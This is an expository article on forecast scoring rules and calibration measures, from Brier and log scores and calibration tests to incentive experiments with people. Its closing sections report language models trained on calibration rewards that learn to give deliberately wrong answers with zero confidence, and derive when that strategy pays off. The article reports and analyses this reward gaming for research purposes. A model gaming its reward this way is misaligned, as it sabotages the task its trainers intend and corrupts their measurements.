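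An advantage of the Brier score is that the forecast closer to the true probability always has the better expected score. Friedman argued that any good score should reward closeness to the true probability by some measure of distance, but according to Bickel, Nau replied that this requirement is hard to justify. Hoessly counts the property in the Brier score's favour. He accepts that Jewson's example conflicts with how people may judge the forecasts, but still recommends the score for comparing models on the same data.

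Jewson considers users who do not know what decisions they will face, but neither side has a decisive argument about which score suits them. Not knowing the threshold does not imply that all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, as the Brier score assumes, or that all log odds are, as the log score assumes. In Jewson's example, the forecast of 0 would lead people with thresholds below 10%, for whom precautions are cheap compared with the damage they prevent, to the wrong decision, while the forecast of 1/4 would do so for people with thresholds between 10% and 25%. If the event is a flood and the precaution is moving a car to higher ground, most users are probably in the first group, so Jewson's preference for 1/4 is the better guide.

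## Small groups and chosen bins in simulation

Suppose the true probabilities in the four groups are exactly 0.02, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. A forecaster who states these probabilities will still miss the observed proportions in most new sets of 200 events, because the observed proportion in a group with true probability p has a variance of p(1 − p)/50. Chance alone produces an RMSE of about 0.054, an MAE of about 0.040 and a deviance of about 4.2.

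A, B and C were all closer to the observed proportions than that. Their worst scores were an RMSE of 0.030, an MAE of 0.0225 and a deviance of 2.82, so we cannot tell from the record which of them is nearest the truth. If the observed proportions were the true probabilities, A would have a lower RMSE than C in about 63% of new records of the same size, and C would have a lower deviance than A in about 62%. The record would have to be about 20 times as long for A to have a 95% chance of a lower RMSE than C, and about 15 times as long for C to have a 95% chance of a lower deviance than A.

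### Weighting by group size

Observed proportions are noisier in small groups, so the RMSE depends on how much weight those groups get. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to every event in a group of 5 and a group of 500, and the true probability is always 0.5. The observed proportion typically misses 0.5 by 0.22 in the small group and by 0.02 in the large one. If both groups count equally, chance alone gives an RMSE of about 0.16, nearly all of it from the small group. Weighting each group by its size reduces the RMSE to about 0.03.

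If the events are independent, these weights make every group add p(1 − p)/N to the expected mean squared gap, where N is the total number of events. A group's size then no longer affects how much noise it adds. Without the weights, RMSE could also rank forecasts differently at the proportion level than at the outcome level. Deviance already includes these weights.

One can also divide each gap by its standard deviation, as Rodríguez does, then square the results and add them. The sum of n(y − f)²/[f(1 − f)] over all groups is Pearson's chi-square, a test statistic and also the approximation to the deviance used earlier.

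### When the chi-square distribution fails

For forecasts fixed in advance, the chi-square distribution implies an average deviance of 1 per group. The actual average for a forecaster who states the true probability can be quite different:

| Events in the group | True probability 0.02 | True probability 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

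According to *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), the chi-square approximation is most reliable when the groups are large and the probabilities are near 0.5. But probabilities near 0.5 don't help when each event is its own group. Each event with a forecast of 0.5 adds 2 ln 2 = 1.386 to the deviance whether or not it happens, so 100 such events always have a deviance of 138.6. A chi-square variable with 100 degrees of freedom exceeds 138.6 only about 0.6% of the time, so the test always rejects these forecasts, even when they are perfect.

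With 100 events and a forecast of 0.1 for each, by contrast, the test is unlikely to reject the forecast even if it is badly wrong. The expected deviance is only 65 if the forecast is right, and the test rejects at the 5% level only if 24 or more events happen. That is almost impossible if the forecast is right, and if the true probability were 0.2, it would happen only about 19% of the time.

Simulations with fitted models show both kinds of failure. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, generated outcomes from logistic regressions with continuous predictors, so that almost every event had its own combination of values. They used five distributions of predictors, between 200 and 5,000 events, and 10,000 simulated data sets for each setting. A test at the 5% level should reject a model of the correct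 form 5% of the time, but in the sparsest settings the deviance and Pearson tests nearly always rejected it. In other settings they had almost no power, meaning they rarely rejected a model of the wrong form. This is expected, because the deviance of a logistic regression fitted to single outcomes depends only on its fitted probabilities.

In *Summary of Fit* (2007), the software company SAS advises users to treat inferences from these statistics "cautiously" when most observations have different predictors. Given the simulations, it would be better not to make such inferences at all.

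### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

The usual remedy is to make groups out of the forecasts. Hosmer and Lemeshow proposed a test of this kind in 1980. In its most common form, the analyst sorts the events by forecast and cuts them into ten groups of equal size. Adding up the forecasts in a group gives the expected number of occurrences, e, which one compares with the actual number, o:

Ĉ = Σ (o − e)² / [n f̄(1 − f̄)]

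Here n is the group's size and f̄ is its average forecast. With g groups, the reference distribution is chi-square with g degrees of freedom if the forecasts were made in advance, and g − 2 degrees if the analyst fitted the model to the same outcomes. The subtraction of 2 is based on simulations, not a proof.

On the 200 events, the statistic is 8.12 for A, 1.50 for B and 0.75 for C. With four degrees of freedom, A's p-value is 0.09, compared with 0.59 from the deviance for the same forecasts. Neither p-value is reliable when the expected count in the first group is 0.1.

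In larger samples the test has about the right error rate. In *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022) simulated calibrated forecasts for 1,024 to 8,192 events, and the test rejected them 4.5% to 6.2% of the time. Its weakness is that the result can depend on the bins.

Henzi and colleagues show this with 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted in 2005. They fitted a logistic regression to 12,000 customers, used another 12,000 to correct its probabilities, and tested the corrected forecasts on the remaining 6,000. They ran the test 80 times, with five ways of forming between 5 and 20 bins. The p-values ranged from 0.00 to 0.91. With ten bins, they were:

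| How the ten bins were formed | p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Equal width | 0.36 |
| Equal size, forecasts on a boundary go to the lower bin | 0.26 |
| Equal size, forecasts on a boundary go to the upper bin | 0.67 |
| Equal size, tied forecasts sorted with non-defaults first | 0.19 |
| Equal size, tied forecasts sorted with defaults first | 0.00 |

Ties were common because the correction gave many customers the same probability. Sorting tied forecasts by outcome is a bad idea because it fills some bins with defaults and others with non-defaults, but an analyst could do it by accident if the data file happened to be in that order. Equal-width bins avoid this problem, yet they gave a p-value of 0.00 with 7 bins and 0.77 with 11. Before the correction, all 80 versions had rejected the forecasts, so the choice of bins matters most when miscalibration is slight.

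The result also depends on the number of events. If forecasts near 0.5 are all one percentage point too high, the expected statistic rises by about 0.4 with 1,000 events and by about 40 with 100,000. For ten groups and forecasts made in advance, the test rejects calibration when the statistic exceeds 18.3. It will therefore hardly ever detect the error in the smaller record and almost always detect it in the larger one, although the error is equally unimportant in both. A p-value indicates whether there are enough data to reveal miscalibration, but it does not measure how large the miscalibration is.

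### Replacements for the test

Henzi and colleagues propose a replacement that works like a bet against the forecaster. They use half of the events to learn how to correct the forecasts with isotonic regression. This method replaces each forecast with the observed proportion among events with similar forecasts, and merges neighbouring groups wherever the proportions would otherwise fall as the forecasts rise. They then bet on the other half. Each event multiplies the stake by the probability that the corrected forecast gave the outcome, divided by the probability that the original forecast gave it.

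If the original forecasts are calibrated, the expected final stake is at most 1, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 5%. The logarithm of the stake is half the amount by which the correction lowers the deviance on the second half of the events. The test averages the stake over many random splits so that the result depends less on any one split.

For the credit card model, the average stake was 7 × 10²⁸ before the correction, 20.04 after it, and 6.14 with a smoother version of the correction. The test is cautious. In the simulations it rejected calibrated forecasts at most 1% of the time, and it needed more than about 2,000 events to detect slight errors reliably. Ebrahim and El-Kotory found that it missed real errors in their settings.

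They recommend five other tests, all of which had about the right error rate with 500 or more events and were better than Hosmer–Lemeshow at detecting slight errors:

- The McCullagh and Osius–Rojek tests keep Pearson's statistic but compare it with the mean and variance it actually has when every event is its own group.
- The le Cessie–van Houwelingen test averages the differences between outcomes and forecasts over neighbouring events.
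- The Stute–Zhu test adds up these differences in order of forecast, and simulates new outcomes from the model to see how far the running total should stray from zero.
- The GiViTI test fits a curve that predicts the outcomes from the forecasts and checks whether the two agree.

The McCullagh test was the most powerful. With only 200 events, it rejected more than 70% of models that left out a strong interaction between two predictors.

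Another test, Spiegelhalter's, rejected almost nothing in these simulations. It sums (y − f)(1 − 2f) over all events, which gives the number of events times the difference between twice the Brier score and MAE. It therefore checks whether MAE is twice the Brier score, as it must be for calibrated forecasts. One likely reason it rejected so little is that Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested models on the outcomes used to fit them. Maximum likelihood makes the differences y − f sum to zero when weighted by any predictor, and 1 − 2f is often close to such a weight. Forecasts made in advance don't have this constraint, so the test may do better on them.

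A test with good error rates in simulation can still miss a particular fault. Ebrahim and El-Kotory fitted a model to 188 births, leaving out two interactions that earlier researchers had found. Neither the five recommended tests (p-values from 0.12 to 0.94) nor Hosmer–Lemeshow rejected the model, but the grouped deviance did (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence in favour of the deviance, because only 17 combinations of predictors occurred more than once, and the test often rejects correct models in data that sparse. The true model is also unknown, since the interactions were found in the same births. A plot of observed proportions against forecasts was more informative, because it showed that they diverged at forecasts of about 0.4 to 0.5.

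### Splitting the Brier score

Groups formed from forecasts can also serve to measure miscalibration. In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, a decomposition that Dimitriadis and colleagues build on. Sort the events into groups with the same forecast, and write b for the base rate. As before, the mean squared error within a group with forecast f and observed proportion y is (f − y)² + y(1 − y). Averaged over all N events, the second term equals b(1 − b) minus the variance of the observed proportions around the base rate. Therefore

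Brier score = Σ (n/N)(f − y)² − Σ (n/N)(y − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first term is called calibration, although it measures miscalibration. The second, resolution, is large if the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every forecaster. For the 200 events it is 0.2356.

The log score splits in the same way. Dividing the deviances by 2N turns the residual deviance into the calibration term and the null deviance into the resolution term. If each group contains the events with the same forecast, deviance explained is therefore one minus the ratio of the calibration term to the resolution term.

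The split is exact only if all forecasts in a bin are equal. If the forecasts differ and the analyst uses their average, the three parts no longer add up to the Brier score.

### Binned calibration error

Machine learning researchers usually report the calibration part alone. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

ECE = Σ (n/N) |f̄ − y|

where f̄ is the average forecast in a bin. This is an MAE against the observed proportions of the bins, weighted by size. The root-mean-square version squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root afterwards, so it is the corresponding RMSE. If all forecasts in each bin are equal, its square is Murphy's calibration term.

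| Forecasts | ECE | Root-mean-square version | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.0045 | 0.009 | 0.0882 | 0.1475 |
| B | 0.0150 | 0.030 | 0.0882 | 0.1483 |
| C | 0.0225 | 0.026 | 0.0882 | 0.1481 |
| 0.11 for groups 1 and 2, 0.65 for groups 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.0729 | 0.1627 |
| 0.38 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2356 |

A forecaster who gives every event a probability of 0.38 gets a perfect zero on both versions of the calibration error, despite having no resolution. The forecaster who uses only 0.11 and 0.65 also gets zero, because 11 of the 100 events in the first two groups happened and 65 of the 100 in the last two. Combining the groups gives this forecaster easier targets than A, B and C have. Neither version should therefore be used to choose the best forecaster without a measure of resolution or a proper score.

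### The upward bias of binned errors

Even perfectly calibrated forecasts have a positive ECE on almost any real record, because chance moves the observed proportions and the absolute value counts every gap as an error. For the root-mean-square version, the size of the effect follows from the variance of a proportion. If average p(1 − p) is 0.1474, as in the example, the typical error of a perfectly calibrated forecaster is:

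| Bins | 200 events | 2,000 events | 20,000 events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| 15 | 0.105 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.192 | 0.061 | 0.019 |

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias for realistic forecasts, using ten neural networks that recognize objects in photographs. Each network outputs a label and a confidence level, and the yes-or-no event is whether the label is correct. They fitted smooth curves to the networks' confidence levels and to how often the labels were correct. They then simulated new data from these curves, which let them calculate the true calibration error and compare the binned estimate with it. The usual estimate, with 15 bins of equal width, was biased in all three collections of photographs, and the bias was worst when the simulated network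 was perfectly calibrated.

Binning can also bias the estimate downwards. If half the forecasts in a bin are too high and half are too low, the errors cancel out. With few events, the upward bias from chance tends to be larger, while with unlimited data only the downward bias remains. The best number of bins therefore grows with the number of events. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper limits on the bias and find the number of bins that minimizes it.

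The bias makes slight miscalibration hard to detect. In another simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, a test with a 5% false alarm rate needed more than 10,000 events to reliably detect a calibration error of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500 events, the error had to exceed 10 points. So a published ECE of 0.02 for a network tested on a few thousand photographs could be almost entirely noise.

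### Correcting the bias

The simplest improvement is to give every bin the same number of events. Neural networks' forecasts are often nearly certain, so equal-width bins put most events in the top bin and leave only a few in the others, where the observed proportions are very noisy. In the simulations, every binned estimator had less bias when the bins held the same number of events.

One can also subtract the variance due to chance from the mean squared gap. In a bin with n events and observed proportion y, an unbiased estimate of this variance is y(1 − y)/(n − 1). For the 200 events it averages 0.0030, which is more than each forecaster's mean squared gap (0.0001 for A, 0.0009 for B and 0.0007 for C). The corrected values are all negative, so the record contains no evidence that any of the forecasters is miscalibrated.

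Roelofs and colleagues propose a different method, which keeps adding bins of equal size as long as the observed proportions rise from each bin to the next. Its average bias was about 30% smaller than the noise-subtracting method's on realistic networks, but subtracting noise worked better on perfectly calibrated ones. When the researchers used each estimate to choose among three ways of correcting a network's probabilities, their estimate led to the same choice as the best available reference for seven of ten networks, while the usual estimate did so for three.

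Smoothing avoids bins by averaging the outcomes of neighbouring events, giving the closest ones more weight. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, lists a smooth version of ECE among the remedies for the loss of detail that bins cause. But the analyst must choose how much to smooth, and this choice can matter as much as the number of bins. The smoothed estimator that Roelofs and colleagues tested had the least bias for perfectly calibrated networks but by far the most for realistic ones.

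Dimitriadis and colleagues correct the forecasts with isotonic regression, which needs no choice of bins because the outcomes determine the groups. They measure miscalibration as the difference in mean score between the original and corrected forecasts, and resolution as the difference in mean score between the corrected forecasts and the base rate. In the example this gives the same split as before, since the observed proportions already rise with the forecasts. The upward bias remains because the method fits the correction to the same outcomes it uses for scoring, so the corrected forecasts can never score worse than the originals, even when the originals are exactly right.

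*V-ECE* (2026) deals with this by scoring the correction on events that were not used to fit it. For the absolute version of the error, the correction need only show whether the forecasts in each region are too high or too low. If they look too high in the first half of the data, the method measures how far they exceed the observed proportion in the second half, counting the result as negative if they are too low there. Chance gaps in the second half then cancel out on average. A correction in the wrong direction makes the estimate too small, but such mistakes are most likely where the true gap is close to zero and their effect is small. The estimate therefore tends to be too low, so a clearly positive value is good evidence of miscalibration, while a value near zero may only mean that there were too few data to learn the correction.

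An analyst can also keep a biased measure and work out how large it would be by chance. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes tests of calibration based on any chosen measure, such as ECE, the Brier score or the log score. The analyst simulates many sets of outcomes from the forecasts themselves, calculates the measure for each, and sees whether the real value is unusual among them. This is easy and would make many published calibration errors more informative.

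### The best achievable prediction

The saturated model is affected by the same noise. No set of forecasts with one probability per group can beat it on the data that supplied its proportions, but on new events it is just another estimate. If a forecaster uses the proportion observed in n earlier events as the forecast for a new one, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n)

Suppose again that the true probabilities are 0.02, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. A saturated model fitted to 50 earlier events per group has an expected Brier score of 0.1503 on new events, which is worse than A's 0.1475, B's 0.1483 and C's 0.1481 would be. Its deviance on new events could also be infinite, because there is a 23% chance that none of the first 50 events in the 0.02 group happens, which leads to a forecast of 0, and that at least one of the next 50 does. With a single earlier event per group, the saturated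 model forecasts only 0 or 1, and its expected squared error is twice what the true probabilities would give.

For predictions of new events, then, deviance explained measures progress towards a ceiling that nobody can reach. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, replace that ceiling with the best prediction achievable from the available information:

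Completeness = (error of a naive forecast − error of the model) / (error of a naive forecast − lowest achievable error)

All the errors are measured on new data, using squared error, the log score or any other loss. The paper illustrates the idea with a yes-or-no outcome that depends on two characteristics, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model forecasts 0 if both are 0, 1 if both are 1, and 0.5 otherwise. In one version, the true probabilities equal these forecasts. In the other, the true probability is instead 0.1 when only the second characteristic is 1, and 0.9 when only the first is. The model's expected squared error is 0.125 in both versions. That is the lowest possible error in the first version, but better forecasts could reduce it to 0.045 in the second.

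With real data, one has to estimate the lowest achievable error. Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table, a saturated model, and score it by ten-fold cross-validation. In one application, people wrote down sequences of eight flips to imitate a fair coin, and the task was to forecast the eighth flip from the first seven. There were 21,975 sequences and 128 possible combinations of the first seven flips. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25. The best psychological model reduced this only to 0.2492, but even the lookup table reduced it only to 0.2441. The model was therefore 14% complete, meaning that it achieved 14% of the table's reduction in error.

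The table needs a lot of data. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, an earlier version of the paper, repeated the exercise with random parts of the sequences. The reported errors are very close to what the formula above predicts if the lowest achievable error is 0.2425:

| Share of the data | Reported error of the lookup table | Error predicted by the formula |
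| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2592 | 0.2582 |
| 20% | 0.2504 | 0.2504 |
| 50% | 0.2458 | 0.2457 |
| 100% | 0.2441 | 0.2441 |

With a tenth of the data, the lookup table did worse than always predicting 0.5. Even with all the data, the table's error of 0.2441 was probably about 0.0016 above the lowest achievable error. That excess is about a fifth of the achievable improvement over 0.5, which is 0.0075, and correcting for it reduces the model's completeness from 14% to about 11%. Both percentages are imprecise because the model improved on 0.5 by only 0.0008, with a standard error of 0.0007.

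If there are too few events for each combination of characteristics, Fudenberg and colleagues suggest replacing the lookup table with a machine learning model. That model may predict less accurately than the best possible model, which would make the model under study look more complete than it is.

Completeness also depends on which information counts as available. A lookup table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips achieved 59% of the full table's improvement. A model that used that number as well as possible would therefore be 100% complete relative to the smaller table and 59% complete relative to the full one. Adding people's typing speed or identity to the available information might lower both figures, even if the forecasts stayed the same.

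The original measure also scores a theory at its best-fitting parameters, however poorly its other possible settings predict. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) calls this "fitted completeness" and proposes a "probabilistic" version that averages over the predictions a theory allows. A flexible theory that allows almost any prediction then scores lower than one that allows only good predictions.

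## Experiments on people and language models rewarded by different scores

The proof that absolute error favours forecasts of 0 or 1 assumes a forecaster who aims for the best expected score. Real forecasters may not notice the incentive, or may care about something else. To test whether forecasters respond to it, researchers have paid people according to different scores and trained language models with those scores as rewards.

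### Linear, quadratic and log payments

A linear rule pays forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened. That probability is one minus the absolute error, so the rule rewards a low outcome-level MAE. Nelson and Bessler (1989), in *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, screened their subjects and kept only those who were risk-neutral for the sums involved. The linear rule produced more extreme forecasts than a quadratic rule, which pays by squared error. The theory held when subjects forecast over many periods, but beginners sometimes missed the best strategy.

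In *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, Palfrey and Wang (2009) compared three scoring rules on 48 Princeton students, 16 for each rule. The students watched recordings of a game in which two players repeatedly chose green or red, and forecast one player's next choice in 35 rounds. A student who gave probability p to the actual choice earned p dollars under the linear rule, 1 − (1 − p)² under the quadratic rule and 1 + 0.45 ln p under the log rule. Because the log rule's payoff falls without limit as p approaches 0, all forecasts had to be between 10% and 90%.

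For a student who believed that green had a 60% chance, saying 90% instead of 60% raised the expected payment from 52 to 58 cents under the linear rule. It lowered the payment from 76 to 67 cents under the quadratic rule and from 70 to 56 cents under the log rule. The forecasts differed as follows:

| Rule | Average distance from 50% | Forecasts of exactly 10% or 90% | Green chosen after a 10% forecast | Green chosen after a 90% forecast |
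| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 19.4 points | 33.2% | 53% | 37% |
| Quadratic | 16.4 points | 19.6% | 36% | 51% |
| Log | 10.2 points | 2.5% | 30% | 0% |

(The last two figures for the log rule come from only 14 forecasts.)

Students made more forecasts at the limits under the linear rule, and those forecasts were worthless. But only a third of the forecasts under that rule were at the limits, whereas a student who maximized expected earnings would have forecast a limit whenever one colour seemed even slightly more likely. The average distance also differed by only 3 points between the linear and quadratic rules, which is less than the difference's standard error of about 3.5.

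The two proper rules differed by 6 points, although in theory both should elicit the same honest forecasts. One possible reason is fear of losses. A student who said 90% and was wrong still earned 19 cents under the quadratic rule but lost 4 cents under the log rule.

### Risk aversion

A proper score makes honesty the best policy for someone who maximizes the expected payment. A risk-averse person gives up some expected payment for a smaller gap between the good and bad results. Under the quadratic rule, if u′ is the value the person places on one more dollar, the best forecast f for a true probability p satisfies

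f/(1 − f) = p/(1 − p) × u′(payment if the event happens) / u′(payment if it does not)

If the event is likely, an honest forecaster earns more when it happens than when it doesn't, so an extra dollar is worth less to them when it happens. The last ratio is therefore below 1, and the best forecast is closer to 50% than p is. Someone who values money by its square root and believes the chance is 80% does best to report about 74%.

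Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, avoid this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, with a higher chance for a smaller squared error. Because there are only two possible payments, anyone who prefers the prize should maximize the chance of getting it, whatever their attitude to risk. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found that paying in lottery chances made people behave as if they were risk-neutral under the quadratic rule.

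### When people know the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule produces honest reports. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a red urn would be selected, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to report the chance of red. The correct report was simply the number they had just seen. A student who reported q had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. About 60 students took part in each version, over ten rounds. All of them had the same incentives, and all of them read that honest reports gave the best chance of winning. Only the other information varied:

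| Further information about the payment | Reports that differed from the stated chance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 21.7% |
| A short description of the procedure | 24.5% |
| The description, and the chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% |
| All of that, and a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% |

Knowing the exact incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. In another version, students saw their chance of winning only after each round, and the rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias.

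Most of the additional false reports were too close to 50%. When the stated chance was not 50%, students who knew the numbers moved towards the centre in 28.3% of reports, compared with 5.8% for students who did not. This move is tempting because it raises the chance of winning on one colour by more than it lowers it on the other. With an 80% chance of red, reporting 70% raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue and lowers it from 96% to 91% if the urn is red. The overall chance falls from 84% to 83%, which costs 8 cents on average. One student explained that staying at 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

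Risk aversion does not seem to cause the false reports. Attitudes to risk should not affect reports under the binarized rule, and students' measured attitudes did not predict their false reports. Misunderstanding explains some of them, since the calculator helped. Danz and colleagues compared the versions and estimate that about 25% of the false reports at chances other than 50% came from failing to combine the two chances of winning. They estimate that another 38% would have occurred without any numbers, and that the remaining 37% came from something else about the incentives, perhaps a wish to hedge. When 162 other participants chose directly among the pairs of chances, with no mention of forecasting, most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning.

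The ordinary quadratic rule did no better. In an online version with 60 participants in each group, 39.2% of reports at chances other than 50% were false with the numbers and 25.6% without them. Artinger, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2010) also concluded that subjects needed both a clearer display of the payments and a short practice period to understand the rule. An online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, summarized in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, suggests that complex incentives do not always give better data than simply asking.

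A bias towards 50% can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition with 142 students, who reported their chances of having won a tournament. Among students who performed equally well, women's reports were 15 points lower than men's when the students did not know the numbers, but only 4 points lower when they did.

Proper scores may still be useful despite these results. The students who knew least about the payment were mostly honest, presumably because they had no reason to lie and believed the statement that honesty was best, which is true only under a proper score. But the squared-error incentive is weak near the honest report, and people who look at it closely may not respond as the theory assumes.

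### Training language models to state probabilities

A language model has no attitude to money, and researchers can train it on a reward many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer based on knowledge.

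Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q after each answer and subtracted the squared error from the reward:

Reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on either mathematics problems or HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. ECE is the binned calibration error described above.

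| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Maths accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Correctness and log | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 | – | – | – |

The Brier reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model trained only on correctness did about as badly as one that always gives 100% confidence, which would have a Brier score and an ECE of 0.37. A model with 62.1% accuracy that always gave 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235. So most of the improvement in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 came from no longer giving near-100% confidence, and only a little came from giving right answers higher confidence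 than wrong ones. On six other sets of questions, the model trained on HotpotQA with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only on correctness.

Damani and colleagues also trained separate models to judge the answers of the correctness-only model, using either the log score or the Brier score. Both kinds of judge had a Brier score of 0.22 on HotpotQA and 0.15 on mathematics. On unfamiliar questions, the judge trained with the log score did better than the other after training on HotpotQA but worse after training on mathematics, so neither score has a clear advantage.

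### Why the reward must not outweigh correctness

Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model can control the event it forecasts, because that event is whether its own answer is correct. It can be perfectly calibrated by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in them. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it did this, and its accuracy, Brier score and ECE were all 0.00.

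A reward for correctness can prevent this if it is large enough. Let λ be the bonus for a correct answer, and L₁(p) and L₀(p) the penalties for stating p when the answer is right and wrong. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right expects

λp − p L₁(p) − (1 − p) L₀(p)

The slope of the expected reward with respect to p is λ − [L₁(p) − L₀(p)], because a small change in stated confidence has no first-order effect near an honest report. A better answer therefore always has a higher expected reward if L₁(p) − L₀(p) never exceeds λ. For the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, and with a bonus of 1 the expected reward is p². For the log score the difference is ln[(1 − p)/p], which has no upper limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

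With a bonus of 1 and the log score, the expected reward is negative whenever p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is below about 0.65. A wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, so the model does better to give one deliberately on those questions. A bounded score can have the same problem if its weight is too high. With twice the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer is better when p is below 0.5.

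Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested these predictions on a model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on HotpotQA questions with two source paragraphs removed, and on the easier problems in the mathematics collection DeepMath:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
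| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and twice Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × log | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Brier or log alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The pattern fits the theory well, including the larger relative losses on hard questions. The log score did no harm at a weight of 0.19, where the condition fails only if the chance of a correct answer is below 1 in 203. Raising any stated confidence below 1 in 203 to that value would remove the remaining incentive to give up.

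Models do not always exploit a faulty reward. On the original HotpotQA questions, the full log reward lowered the accuracy of Tan and colleagues' model by only one point, and it did not make Damani's model collapse either. But in an artificial guessing task where the model was usually unsure, Damani's log reward reduced accuracy to 0, while the Brier reward gave 34.4%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of training, a model learns only from confidence levels it already produces. This may partly explain why some models don't exploit the reward, since a model that never tries giving up cannot learn that doing so earns a higher reward.

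Meeting the condition does not guarantee accuracy in practice. One of Tan's rewards, which penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, met it and still reduced accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems to 33.1%. Across most of the models and datasets, rewards of this kind produced less confident models than rewards that penalize underconfidence more, even though all the rewards were proper.

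### Absolute error as a reward

*SanSi* (2026) explains that the usual reward for correctness works like a linear score on a model's internal probabilities. If a model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities, its expected reward is the probability it gives to the right option, so it does best to put all its probability on one option. Subtracting the probability of the chosen option from the reward makes the average training step follow the Brier score instead. This change gave a lower expected calibration error than ordinary supervised training in each of three runs (0.076 compared with 0.093 on average), with similar accuracy.

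Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, saw the predicted drift to certainty when they trained Qwen3-8B on correctness alone. Its average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. They also come closest to a direct test of absolute error for stated confidence. Their reward is minus the absolute difference between the confidence and a target. The target is the answer's own outcome, the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the question, or a mixture of the two. They apply this reward only to the part of the response that states the confidence, so that it cannot affect the answer. The averages over five sets of mathematics problems were:

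| Reward for stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| None, correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Brier, combined with correctness | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Absolute error, single outcomes, separate | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Absolute error, group shares, separate | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Absolute error, mixture, separate | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Absolute error, mixture, combined with correctness | 57.3% | 0.258 |

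In the fairest comparison, which is between the two combined rewards, absolute error gives an ECE nearly twice as high as the Brier score does, although the two scores seem to do equally well at first sight. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the targets also differ.

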